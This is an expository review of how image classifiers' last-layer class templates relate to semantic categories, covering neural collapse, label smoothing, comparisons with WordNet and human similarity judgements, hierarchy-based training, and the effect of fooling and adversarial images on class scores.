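The five runs are weak evidence by themselves. If the classes were arranged at random, the cat and the dog would be neighbours two times out of three, and they would be neighbours in all five runs about 13% of the time. The difference in accuracy is more persuasive because it gives a reason why training would favour the semantic layout.

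A shortage of features also doesn't guarantee much semantic order in larger networks. Jiang and colleagues prove that with d features and more than d + 1 but no more than 2d classes, the templates can reach the best possible separation by sitting at the two ends of perpendicular axes. ResNet-18 has 512 features, which gives 1,024 such positions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each class would then be at a right angle to all the others, except possibly one directly opposite it, so hammerheads would be no closer to great whites than to nearly every other class.

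### Is the semantic order only a phase?

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) found that semantic order can appear early in training and then fade almost completely. They trained small transformers on three artificial languages, in which they knew every relation between the inputs because they had designed it.

The simplest language has two colours and four shapes. Each input consists of a shade (such as dark red), a variant of a shape (such as a small circle) and a unique identification number. The correct output is one of eight labels, such as "red circle". In the loss, "red circle" is no more related to "red square" than to "blue star".

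Zhao and colleagues calculated the dot products between the last-layer vectors of all 800 inputs and compared them with two ideal patterns. In the semantic pattern, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share (0, 1 or 2). In the collapsed pattern, the similarity is 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise.

Within about 30 epochs, the networks' vectors came to resemble the semantic pattern, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. By epoch 10,000, that correlation had fallen and the correlation with the collapsed pattern had risen. Two inputs with the same label count as similar in both patterns, which could make the patterns harder to tell apart, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels. The correlation with the semantic pattern still rose and then fell.

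The largest models showed both the clearest semantic order and the most complete collapse, so a lack of dimensions can't explain why the order appeared.

The other two languages were closer to real ones, and the collapse was less complete. In one, some categories were much more common than others, and some similarities between labels remained at the end. In the other, the correct category depended on nested grammatical structure. Faint traces of the semantic groups remained after 10,000 epochs, especially in models with vectors of 8 or 16 entries. Eight dimensions are too few to space the 16 labels equally, regardless of training.

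Zhao and colleagues also reproduced the rise and fall in a much simpler model, which adds up the vectors of the input words, rescales the sum to length 1 and applies a linear classifier. Without the rescaling, the model ended in a semantic arrangement instead of a collapsed one. So one design choice can determine whether long training erases the relations between classes.

They suggest that their result also explains the semantic order that Yang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues saw in image classifiers, which would make that order temporary. The evidence for this is indirect. They trained their networks for 10,000 epochs on datasets of 800 to 10,000 examples. Malashin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 200 epochs, and Yang and colleagues still found structure after 1,000.

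Image classifiers show a similar trend, since the correlation with WordNet peaks midway through training and then declines. However, when Malashin and colleagues trained a network under conditions meant to produce collapse, its class centres were still grouped into superclasses at the last epoch, though more weakly than before.

### Label smoothing

Engineers can also push a network towards equal spacing, sometimes unintentionally, by using label smoothing. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing takes a small share α of that probability and spreads it evenly over all C classes, so the target becomes 1 − α + α/C for the correct class and α/C for each wrong one.

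The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is then the class's probability minus its target. With α = 0.1 and three classes, the target for each wrong class is 0.033. For the hammerhead photograph, the model gives the great white a probability of 0.018 and the baseball 0.00002. Both are below the target, so training raises both logits, but it pushes the baseball's up about twice as hard. The loss reaches its minimum when both wrong logits are 3.33 below the hammerhead's, which makes the great white's logit equal to the baseball's.

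Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing interferes with distillation, the method Hinton and colleagues used to train a small "student" network to match a larger "teacher". Label smoothing made teachers more accurate, but their students did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained directly with label smoothing. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information in the scores for the wrong classes. In their plots of the feature vectors, label smoothing gathered each class into a tight cluster, so all the images in a class had nearly the same similarity to other classes.

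*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduces the plots but disputes the conclusion. It argues that smoothing reduces the variation within each class and moves similar classes further apart, making them easier to distinguish without damaging the relations between classes.

The two sides are partly describing different information. A representation can capture how a single image resembles other classes, such as a photograph of a hammerhead that looks more like a great white than most hammerheads do. It can also capture how whole classes relate, such as hammerheads in general resembling great whites more than baseballs. Tight clusters remove the information about single images, but they remove the relations between classes only if the clusters are also equally far apart, which tight clusters need not be.

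*Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) gives some reason to think that the relations between classes survive label smoothing. It found that when the teacher had been trained with label smoothing, distillation at higher temperatures made the student's feature vectors spread out towards semantically similar classes. If smoothing had made all wrong classes equally probable, the teacher's probabilities could not have steered the student towards similar classes in particular. A higher temperature would also make the small differences that remain more influential.

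### Do ordinary classifiers collapse?

Most ordinary classifiers stop well short of neural collapse, even on the images they were trained on. This matters in practice because some methods for detecting unfamiliar images rely on collapse.

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, measured the arrangement of the class means with the effective rank:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

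Here pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along the i-th direction, measured by singular values. If the variation is equal in nine directions and zero in the rest, the effective rank is 9. If a few of those nine dominate, the effective rank is lower. In a simplex ETF, the class means vary equally in C − 1 directions.

| Training method | Effective rank, CIFAR-10 | Effective rank, CIFAR-100 |
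|---|---|---|
| Full collapse (theoretical) | 9 | 99 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 8.6 | 57.1 |
| Loss designed to produce collapse | 9.0 | 99.0 |

Ordinary training came close to equal spacing with ten classes, but with a hundred it left the variation concentrated in far fewer directions than collapse requires. Groups of related classes would produce this pattern, because a few broad differences would account for much of the variation. However, the effective rank can't show whether the groups are semantic.

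Koromilas and colleagues also report a high effective rank within classes and interpret it as high variance. This inference is doubtful, since the effective rank depends only on how the variation is divided among directions, not on its total amount. The distances they report are better evidence that the classes had not collapsed. Under collapse, the average squared distance between images of the same class should be 0, but it was 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.05 on CIFAR-100.

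They attribute this to cross-entropy, which doesn't fix the lengths of vectors. If the templates shrink and the feature vectors grow by the same factor, the logits stay the same while the penalty on the weights falls. So training can keep lowering its objective without making the angles more equal. Their own losses prevent this by fixing all lengths at 1.

Networks trained with these losses were slightly more accurate than ordinary ones, at 73.6% versus 72.1% on CIFAR-100 and up to 76.7% versus 75.4% on ImageNet. A network with enough features evidently doesn't need to place related classes close together to classify images correctly.

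Other measurements of ordinary networks agree that collapse is incomplete:

- *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* reports a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of 0.33 on ImageNet. In one ordinary network it studied, the two closest templates were only 58.4° apart. A modified loss widened this to 81.8°, so the network had room for more even spacing.
- *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) followed a ResNet-50 on a dataset of birds and another of celebrities' faces, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps.
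- Malashin and colleagues found no collapse when they trained with data augmentation, which most practical image classifiers use.

Collapse is even rarer on new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that, across several datasets and architectures, collapse occurred reliably on training images in many settings but not on test images. Stronger collapse on training images sometimes coincided with worse performance on test images and new tasks. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the field, also concludes that collapse in training doesn't guarantee good results on test images, and notes that the mathematical models cover only the training set.

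Findings on new images conflict. Galanti and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, reported that collapse carries over to test images and even to new classes. The disagreement may come partly from how strictly studies define collapse. Test images can move closer to their class means during training, which would count as a tendency towards collapse, without ever coming near zero variance.

The mistakes of trained networks also suggest that relations between classes survive. At the end of training, the ResNet-50 that Malashin and colleagues tested still confused mainly related classes, which a fully collapsed network would have no tendency to do. Bersch and colleagues found neighbourhoods of classes in ImageNet classifiers, which would not have formed if the class templates were equally spaced.

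## How well do the network's groupings match human categories?

The network's groupings only partly match human categories. Trained networks' groupings match WordNet much better than untrained networks' do, and a class's name predicts its template fairly well. But people mostly judge similarity by what things are, while networks rely more on how things look and where they appear. People and networks differ most on broad comparisons, such as whether a lizard is more like a dog or a fern.

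### The depth of shared categories

Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, measured how specific a category the most similar classes in a network share. Their measure, Similarity Depth, requires no images because it uses only the class templates:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of templates and rescale the values to between 0 and 1.
2. Divide the classes into clusters with a standard algorithm, or leave them all in one cluster.
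3. Within each cluster, link the most similar pair of classes, then the next most similar, and so on. Skip any link that would close a loop, and stop when all the classes are connected. This produces a maximum spanning tree, which has one link fewer than it has classes.
4. For each link, find the most specific WordNet category that contains both classes and note its depth, counting "entity" as level 1.
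5. Average the depths of all the links.

The golden retriever is at level 18 of WordNet, below "dog" at level 14, "carnivore" at 12 and "animal" at 7. A link from the retriever to another breed of dog therefore scores at least 14. A link from the retriever to the garbage truck scores only 4, because the most specific category they share is "whole".

These are the results for the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet without clustering:

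| Source of the similarities | Type | Similarity Depth |
|---|---|---|
| MaxViT | hybrid | 7.08 |
| DenseNet121 | convolutional | 7.13 |
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 7.29 |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 7.33 |
| MobileNetV2 | convolutional | 7.34 |
| Swin | transformer | 7.58 |
| EfficientNetV2 | convolutional | 7.62 |
| ViT-B | transformer | 7.64 |
| DINOv2 | transformer, trained without labels | 7.68 |
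| CLIP | image and text model | 7.82 |
| WordNet's own similarities | | 8.52 to 8.56 |

DINOv2 and CLIP have no class templates, so Filus and colleagues compared the features of each class's images instead. The differences between the other networks are too small to rank them, because DenseNet121's score varied from 6.66 to 7.36 depending on the clustering method, more than the gap between the best and worst of the eight classifiers in the table.

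Filus and colleagues conclude that networks group classes by specific categories. They cite earlier work in which shared categories deeper than level 5 were associated with greater similarity. But depth means different things in different parts of WordNet. Level 7 is "animal" for the retriever but "container" for the garbage truck, and the coral reef is itself only at level 8. An average of 7.5 could also come from a mixture of very good and very poor links, such as half at level 11 and half at level 4. Filus and colleagues give no figure for randomly chosen links, so it is hard to say how much of the depth comes from training.

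Similarity Depth rose quickly at the start of training and later declined, as did the correlation with WordNet that Malashin and colleagues measured.

### Rebuilding the tree

Similarity Depth uses only a network's strongest links. In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction* (2023), Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues tried to recover a whole taxonomy. They recorded the activations of a network's units on test images and linked every pair of units whose activations had a rank correlation above 0.3. The resulting "co-activation graph" includes the output unit for each class, so its links show which internal units tend to be active when a class's score is high.

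Next, they turned each unit's position in the graph into a vector and repeatedly merged the two closest clusters until only one remained. The order of the merges forms a tree. To name its clusters, they matched them with WordNet categories, using a score for how well cluster C fits category t:

F(C, t) = 2N_C,t / (N_C + N_t)

N_C is the number of classes in the cluster, N_t is the number in the category, and N_C,t is the number in both. If there are ten dog classes, and a cluster of eight classes contains six of them, the cluster's score for "dog" is 12/18, or 0.67.

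Horta and colleagues then compared the relations in the extracted tree with those in WordNet, again using a score where 1 means perfect agreement. In the version below, a class is correctly placed if it falls under any of its WordNet ancestors. For example, "German shepherd" can be directly under "dog", although WordNet has "shepherd dog" in between.

| Network | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
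| Untrained VGG-16 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-100) or ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| The same ResNet, also trained on broader groups | 0.40 | 0.46 |

These are the best scores from many combinations of settings, so they somewhat overstate the match. Naming the clusters with WordNet's own categories also makes any tree look more like WordNet. But the untrained network had the same advantage and scored only 0.03 on ImageNet. Training therefore produces a considerable part of the human taxonomy, though far from all of it. Since the graph covers units throughout the network, the result doesn't show how much of the taxonomy is in the feature vector alone.

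### Predicting templates from words

Researchers can also compare a network's groupings with the meanings of the class names. A text encoder is a network that turns a word or phrase into a vector, called a text embedding, and phrases with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, compared the embeddings of class names with the templates of BEiT, a vision transformer trained on the 21,841 classes of a larger version of ImageNet.

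For each of the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, researchers found the k classes with the most similar templates and the k classes with the most similar names, then measured the overlap between the two sets. If k is 5 and two classes appear in both sets, the overlap is 40%. Templates agreed with names better than average feature vectors did, for every k tested (3, 5 and 10) and for averages of up to 50 images per class.

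Templates also did better than average feature vectors in a practical test. Méndez and colleagues trained two versions of a small network to convert text embeddings into BEiT's feature space. One learned from 1,000 class names paired with templates, and the other from the same names paired with average feature vectors. On a set of captioned photographs, the version trained with templates ranked a correct caption highest for 32.3% of images, compared with 21.1% for the version trained with averages.

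In the comparison of neighbours, this agreement with language is less independent than it seems. The text encoder came from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as captions, so its embeddings may partly reflect what things look like. BEiT's training labels included broad categories such as "mammal" alongside narrow ones such as "chihuahua", which could have taught it something about the hierarchy.

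If templates and names are arranged similarly, it should be possible to predict one from the other. Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, do this with a linear map P. They choose P to minimise

Σ ‖P z_c − w_c‖² + λ‖P‖²

over the classes that the classifier knows. Here z_c is CLIP's text embedding of a description of class c, w_c is the class's template, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large entries in P. The solution is

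P = (Σ w_c z_cᵀ)(Σ z_c z_cᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The predicted template for a new class u is P z_u. Adding this template to the final layer lets the classifier recognise u without any training images of it.

Heyden and colleagues tested 11 classifiers with four versions of CLIP. On AWA2, a set of animal photographs, most combinations chose the right one of ten new animals 60 to 80% of the time. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 22 to 36%. Part of the gap comes from the number of options, since guessing among the fifty new bird species would be right 2% of the time, compared with 10% for the animals. Heyden and colleagues attribute the gap to the fine distinctions between birds, which the known classes don't cover well.

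Researchers can estimate in advance where the map will fail. P discards any part of z_u that lies outside the space spanned by the text embeddings of the known classes. The length of this part, ρ, ranges from 0, when the known classes fully cover the new description, to 1, when they don't cover it at all. Accuracy tended to fall as ρ rose. The blue whale had an unusually high ρ, and its predicted template did worse than a template made from labelled photographs. Across AWA2, the predicted templates were about as good as averages of two labelled photographs per class. Text descriptions therefore help predict where a classifier would place a new animal, though they are less informative than a few labelled photographs.

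### People's judgements of similarity

WordNet and text embeddings are only indirect evidence of how people group things. A more direct method is the odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one least like the others. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compares 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects with choices derived from the penultimate layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network's choice in each set of three was the picture left after pairing the two whose feature vectors had the largest dot product.

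The researchers used each set of choices to calculate a small number of dimensions that could predict the answers. People's choices gave 68 dimensions and the network's gave 70, and each object had a score of zero or more on every dimension. The similarities between objects calculated from the two sets had a correlation of 0.55, so the network's similarities account for about 30% of the variation in people's.

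The dimensions help explain the remaining mismatch. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, classified them as semantic, visual, mixed or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, such as "food". The network also had some semantic dimensions, but more of its dimensions were visual, such as "round" or "green", or mixed. Four other networks also had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which was trained on captions, but it was still present.

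Even dimensions that seemed to match differed in content. Animals consistently scored highly on the human dimension for animals, but on the network's closest counterpart, some animals scored very low while cages and mesh scored high. Mahner and colleagues also found that in many cases people and the network chose the same odd one out based on different dimensions, so the rate at which their choices agreed overstates how often they relied on the same dimensions.

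Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected new judgements to find out which distinctions cause the disagreement. The three pictures came from broadly different categories in the coarse task and from the same category in the fine task. In the class-boundary task, two pictures showed the same class and the third showed another. The researchers scored each model by how often it agreed with the majority of people. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

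| Task | Lowest model | Highest model | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1% (ViT-B classifier) | 57.4% (DINOv2) | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0% (ViT-B classifier) | 62.9% (DINOv1) | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4% (CapPa, trained on captions) | 93.7% (ViT-L classifier) | 89.2% |

Classifiers did best on class boundaries, the distinction their training labels required. On the coarse task, the ViT-B classifier did barely better than guessing. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that models capture similarity among closely related things but not the broader structure. Their fine-task results are less favourable than this suggests, since most models fell well short of the agreement among people there too.

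The coarse result is compatible with the high superclass accuracy that Malashin and colleagues measured, because the tasks test different things. The final layer can classify a lizard as an animal if some direction separates lizards from man-made objects. The odd-one-out task depends on the overall similarity of the vectors, including all the features unrelated to being an animal. In the ViT-B classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. The cross-entropy loss does little to separate classes that the network is unlikely to confuse.

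The method of comparing vectors probably contributes as well. Raw dot products depend on the vectors' lengths and on the component they all share. Muttenthaler and colleagues used human judgements to learn a linear transformation of a large vision model's vectors, without changing the model itself. The transformed vectors gave the human answer for 61.7% of new triplets from the set of 1,854 objects, close to the 66.7% maximum that disagreement among people allows. Much of the human grouping was therefore already present in that model's vectors, but with the features weighted differently.

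The best layer for the comparison also depends on the network. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) found that agreement with people peaked in the final layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle layers of vision transformers trained on images and text. Results from a transformer's last layers may therefore understate how closely the whole network matches human judgements.

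### Do mistakes follow the similarities?

If the arrangement of templates affects a network's answers, the network should mostly confuse classes with similar templates. To test this, Filus and colleagues built a second tree from each network's mistakes, in which the links join the pairs of classes that it confuses most often. They then measured the overlap between the two trees:

compliance = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁|

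E₁ and E₂ are the sets of links in the two trees. If E₁ comes from the mistakes, compliance is the share of common confusions that the templates account for. If E₁ comes from the templates, it is the share of pairs of classes with close templates that the network often confuses. A more lenient version counts a link as shared if any path connects its two classes in the other tree. It is informative only when there are several clusters, because in a single tree a path connects every pair.

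Networks with greater Similarity Depth tended to have higher compliance, so their mistakes were easier to predict from their templates. The evidence comes from only eight networks, whose Similarity Depths are very close. Each class also had only 100 test images, so the weaker links between confused classes may depend on a handful of mistakes.

Fröhlich and colleagues studied which classes the network confuses, using a method called GRAPHIC. It represents each class as a point, with an arrow from one class to another when the network mistakes the first for the second. A standard algorithm then searches for communities, groups of classes that the network confuses with each other more often than it would if its errors were spread at random.

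In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the communities included animals, trees and humans. They matched the dataset's 20 official superclasses poorly, mostly because of how the superclasses are defined. CIFAR-100 divides mammals among several superclasses, partly by size, whereas most people would group them together.

Confusions within a sensible group can still have a superficial cause. The network often mistook maples for oaks. In the dataset, maples usually have red or yellow autumn leaves, while oaks are mostly green. Fröhlich and colleagues changed the leaf colour in five photographs of each species. The network then correctly classified one maple it had mistaken for an oak, and it gave "oak" a lower probability for all five recoloured oaks. Ten edited images are a small sample, but they suggest that the network distinguished the species partly by the season of the photograph.

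Classifiers can also confuse unrelated classes that appear in the same photographs. Those trained on the activations of an earlier layer often mistook flatfish for men, but not the reverse. Many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding up the fish.

Other mistakes reflect labels that people also find ambiguous. When 31 people labelled the images of men, women, boys, girls and babies, they confused boys, girls and babies much as the network did, though less often. Separating these classes perfectly would therefore not bring the network closer to human judgement.

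### Is "semantic" the right word?

Researchers often call a network's grouping of classes semantic because it agrees with WordNet. The word fits reasonably well, since training makes the groups resemble a human taxonomy and descriptions of new classes help predict their templates. Some groupings also go beyond obvious resemblance. For example, GoogLeNet grouped Chihuahuas with Great Danes.

The word "semantic" is less convincing as an explanation of how the order arises. Photographs are an ordinary classifier's only source of information about which classes are related. DINOv2 receives no labels, yet its Similarity Depth is slightly greater than that of any of the eight classifiers without clustering. This is what one would expect if much of the order comes from appearance, though Filus and colleagues find it surprising.

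Their examples of poor links support this view. In one network, the class most similar to "coral reef" in part of the tree was the rock beauty, a fish that lives on reefs. WordNet puts the two far apart because one is a place and the other is an animal. The same network linked the reef with boletes, mushrooms that grow in clusters much as corals do. Another network linked toucans with green mambas, probably because both have green markings and similar surroundings. It also linked robins with stages, perhaps because some musical instruments resemble branches.

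Objects that are used together but look different are a useful test. WordNet lists the golf cart as both a vehicle and golf equipment, so it is related to both the car and the golf ball. A network can learn the relation to the car from the cart's wheels and body. It can learn the relation to the ball only if carts and balls appear in similar scenes, because nothing about the cart's shape suggests it. Bersch and colleagues found that the holster's nearest neighbours were weapons. The network may have learned what a holster is for, but the result could also arise because photographs of holsters often show guns.

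A network can also group things that look alike but belong to different human categories. In *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval*, Barz and Denzler (2018) mention a network that learned from images alone that pears are similar to bottles. People notice the resemblance too, but they also know that a pear is a fruit and a bottle is a container.

Agreement with WordNet doesn't by itself show that a network groups images by meaning, because related things often look alike and appear in similar places. Cases where meaning and appearance conflict are more informative, and in most of the examples above the network groups images by appearance or setting. "Visual and contextual similarity that partly tracks meaning" would describe the evidence more accurately than "semantic similarity". How much meaning a network captures also depends on its training, since training with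 captions reduced the visual bias in CLIP.

### Training with a human hierarchy

A network can also learn a human hierarchy directly. Barz and Denzler decide where each class belongs before training begins. They define the similarity of classes u and v as

s(u, v) = 1 − height(A) / height(tree)

where A is the most specific category that contains both, and a category's height is the number of steps down to its lowest class. In a small tree of height 3, dogs and cats meet at "mammal", which has height 1, so their similarity is 2/3. Dogs and trout meet at "animal", which has height 2, so theirs is 1/3.

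Each class then gets a vector of length 1, chosen so that the dot product of any two vectors equals the similarity of their classes. The first class goes at an arbitrary point, and each later class adds one coordinate. This gives (1, 0, 0) for the dog, (0.67, 0.75, 0) for the cat and (0.33, 0.15, 0.93) for the trout. During training, the loss for an image is 1 minus the dot product of its vector and its class's vector. A second version adds a small amount of cross-entropy loss.

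Barz and Denzler tested the result by using each test image to search for similar ones. The retrieval score below, which has a maximum of 1, gives partial credit for images of related classes and is averaged over the first 250 results. The other columns show classification accuracy, including on a set of 555 North American bird species with only about 24,000 training images.

| Training | Retrieval, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 (PyramidNet) | Accuracy, birds (no pretraining) |
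|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.713 | 73.9% | 81.4% | 33.4% |
| Hierarchy | 0.790 | 49.0% | 79.9% | 57.5% |
| Hierarchy and cross-entropy | 0.824 | 69.2% | 80.5% | 59.5% |

The hierarchy improved retrieval in every test, partly because the score uses the same kind of similarity that the training imposed. The effect on accuracy varied. On ImageNet, using the hierarchy alone lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points, and adding cross-entropy recovered most of that drop. On the bird images, accuracy rose by 26 points, probably because knowing which species are related makes up for a shortage of photographs. The method also ties the vectors closely to the classes in the tree, and Barz and Denzler note that it may not work well for new classes.

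Muttenthaler and colleagues used human judgements instead of a fixed tree. Their transformed model answered ten million odd-one-out questions about ImageNet photographs, and they fine-tuned other models to give similar answers. The ViT-B classifier's agreement with people on the coarse task rose from 36.1% to 65.7%. The new figure is higher than the agreement among people because the model is compared with the majority answer, and individuals often differ from the majority.

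Fine-tuning also made the models more useful for other tasks. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy improved for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

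## What do fooling and adversarial images do to the vector?

Fooling images tend to raise the score of one class without raising the scores of related classes. Adversarial images start from a real photograph, and their vectors can keep traces of the original class or resemble those of the class they imitate. The result depends on how similar the two classes are, how strong the attack is and how the network was trained.

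### Images evolved for a single score

Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced fooling images, searched for images that maximized AlexNet's softmax probability for each ImageNet class. Their algorithm kept the best image so far for every class and repeatedly made random changes to one of these images. If the changed image got a higher probability for any class than that class's current best, it replaced that image.

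*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* tested two kinds of images. For the first, each pixel changed independently, so the pictures looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the median probability over all classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. For the second, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced symmetrical and repeating patterns. These images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, similar to real photographs.

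Many of the patterned images contained something typical of their class. The starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the remote control image had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues argue that, to be assigned to a class, an image needs only the features that set the class apart, not everything its members usually have. When they erased some copies of a repeated element, the class's probability often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it, even in arrangements that no real object would have.

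Within a single run, the best images for three kinds of lizard looked alike, and so did those for three kinds of toy dog. Another run produced different images for the same classes, but they were again similar within each group. The images in a group probably looked alike because they descended from one another. The best image for one lizard class can become the best for another after a few small changes if it already scores fairly well there. The search therefore probably passed through images that raised the scores of related classes together, even if the final images distinguished between those classes.

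Cats and dogs were the hardest classes to fool. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment can't separate. ImageNet has so many photographs of cats and dogs that the network may have learned these classes better. Alternatively, a high softmax probability requires an image that scores high for one spaniel and low for all the others, and such an image may have been hard to find.

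### Fooling newer networks

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two later networks. They also tested nearly empty images, which differed from a black picture in only 1 to 4% of their pixels. The table shows the median probability of the intended class:

| Network | Patterns | Static | Static, longer search | Nearly empty images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
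| AlexNet | 90.8% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

AlexNet's apparent resistance to static disappeared when the search ran longer. The vision transformer was the easiest to fool with static, and ResNet-50 the hardest. Retraining the networks with fooling images as an extra class helped in some cases. ResNet-50's median for static fell to 2.6%, for example, but nearly empty images still reached 99.7% with a longer search.

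Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier assigns each class a far larger region of possible images than real photographs occupy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how many dimensions such a region has. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a network was confident of a chosen class, and repeated this many times. They then calculated the participation ratio of the resulting images:

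(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the images along the j-th direction. Like the effective rank, the ratio is 20 if the variance is spread equally over 20 directions. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the images that it confidently assigned to one class had a ratio above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, the number of pixel values, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a class.

Random noise already varies in every direction, so the high ratio partly reflects the starting points. But it could stay that high only if the search found a confidently classified image near almost any starting point. This helps explain why fooling images are so easy to find. The ratio doesn't show what happens to the scores of the other classes.

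### A high score without its relatives

In the fooling strips in Bendale and Boult's figure, the intended class has a high score, but related classes lack their usual pattern of high scores. Many strips also have dark blue lines, which mark classes with unusually low scores. Bendale and Boult attribute the missing pattern to the search that produced the images, which raised one class's probability without adjusting the scores of related classes.

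For example, suppose a fooling image activates only the invented classifier's feature for a hammer-shaped head, so that h = (0, 0, 0, 3).

| | Photograph, h = (2, 1, 0, 1) | Fooling image, h = (0, 0, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hammerhead logit | 8 | 9 |
| Great white logit | 4 | −3 |
| Baseball logit | −3 | 0 |
| Probability of hammerhead | 0.982 | 0.9999 |

The network assigns higher confidence to the fooling image than to the photograph, although the fooling image has no shark's body and no water. The score for great white has fallen from 4 to −3, below the score for baseball.

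The classifier is more confident about the fooling image because the other classes add less to the softmax denominator, relative to the hammerhead's term. For the photograph, the great white's term is exp(4 − 8), or 0.018, times the hammerhead's, and accounts for nearly all the probability not assigned to the hammerhead. For the fooling image, the ratio is exp(−3 − 9), or 0.000006. The hammerhead's score rose by only one point, so most of the gain in confidence came from the seven-point drop in the great white's score.

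The body and water features add equally to both shark scores, so they can't produce this gain. Stretching the photograph's feature vector to the length of the fooling image's would raise the hammerhead's probability only to 0.993. A search for high probability therefore favours features that distinguish a class from similar classes over features they share.

Bendale and Boult also attribute the many very low scores to the denominator, an explanation they call likely but didn't test. In a network with 1,000 classes, even unlikely classes add up. If the intended class has a logit of 9 and the other 999 have logits of 0, its probability is 0.89. Lowering all the others to −3 raises it to 0.994. Lowering them further adds little, so the denominator doesn't explain why scores would fall much below that. Hinton and colleagues warn that training hardly constrains very negative logits, so another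 reason may be that strange images push these scores down more or less by accident.

A network can be very confident in one class and still score related classes well above unrelated ones. A probability of 99% only means that every other class's logit is at least 4.6 points lower, so a great white 5 points below the hammerhead could still be far above a baseball. Doubling the photograph's feature vector makes the network more confident but leaves the great white's logit 14 points above the baseball's. Searching for one high probability thus often loses this pattern, but an attacker who aimed for the whole pattern could produce it.

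### One image that matches many labels

CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, scores a caption by the cosine similarity between the caption's vector and the image's. This score has no softmax denominator, so one image can score highly for many captions at once. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) optimised single images to match many captions by raising the lowest of the similarities. Their objective did not penalise high scores for other captions.

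They made three such images, each with a different method, for 25 randomly chosen ImageNet labels. Each image scored higher on those labels than at least 97.9% of real photographs of the same classes. On the 975 untargeted labels, the images still outscored 74 to 89% of the real photographs on average.

To test whether the effect depends on the labels' meanings, Freiberger and colleagues made images for half of the more specific terms under "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument". With a few exceptions, each image scored only slightly lower on the other half of its category's terms. They conclude that fooling images generalise to related labels. A fooling image can therefore raise the scores of related classes, even though the strips in the OpenMax figure might suggest otherwise.

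Part of this effect is probably unrelated to meaning, because most labels scored well and 25 random labels can't be close in meaning to all the rest. Salvatore and colleagues found that in one version of CLIP, white noise has a similarity of about 0.25 to a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", while real photographs of cats reach only about 0.3. In a different version of CLIP, one of Freiberger and colleagues' images averaged about 0.27 on untargeted labels. That is high compared with real photographs but may be only slightly above the score for noise.

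CLIP also places captions and photographs in separate regions of its vector space. An image whose vector moves towards the captions' region becomes more similar to every caption, whatever it describes. Freiberger and colleagues' images outscored 98–99.9% of real photographs on the targeted labels, but only 1–3% after the two regions were shifted closer together. New images made for the shifted model outscored 39–63%. Much of the original advantage therefore seems to have come from the gap between the regions. Comparing some dog terms with other dog terms can't separate this general advantage from a semantic one.

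### A hammerhead labelled "scuba diver"

An adversarial image is made by altering a real photograph, so its vector starts from a normal pattern. The last strip in the OpenMax figure comes from a photograph of a hammerhead with nearly invisible changes that make AlexNet classify it as a scuba diver. Bendale and Boult report that the image's scores still differ clearly from those of a real scuba diver image. After they blurred the image slightly, their system classified it as a hammerhead again.

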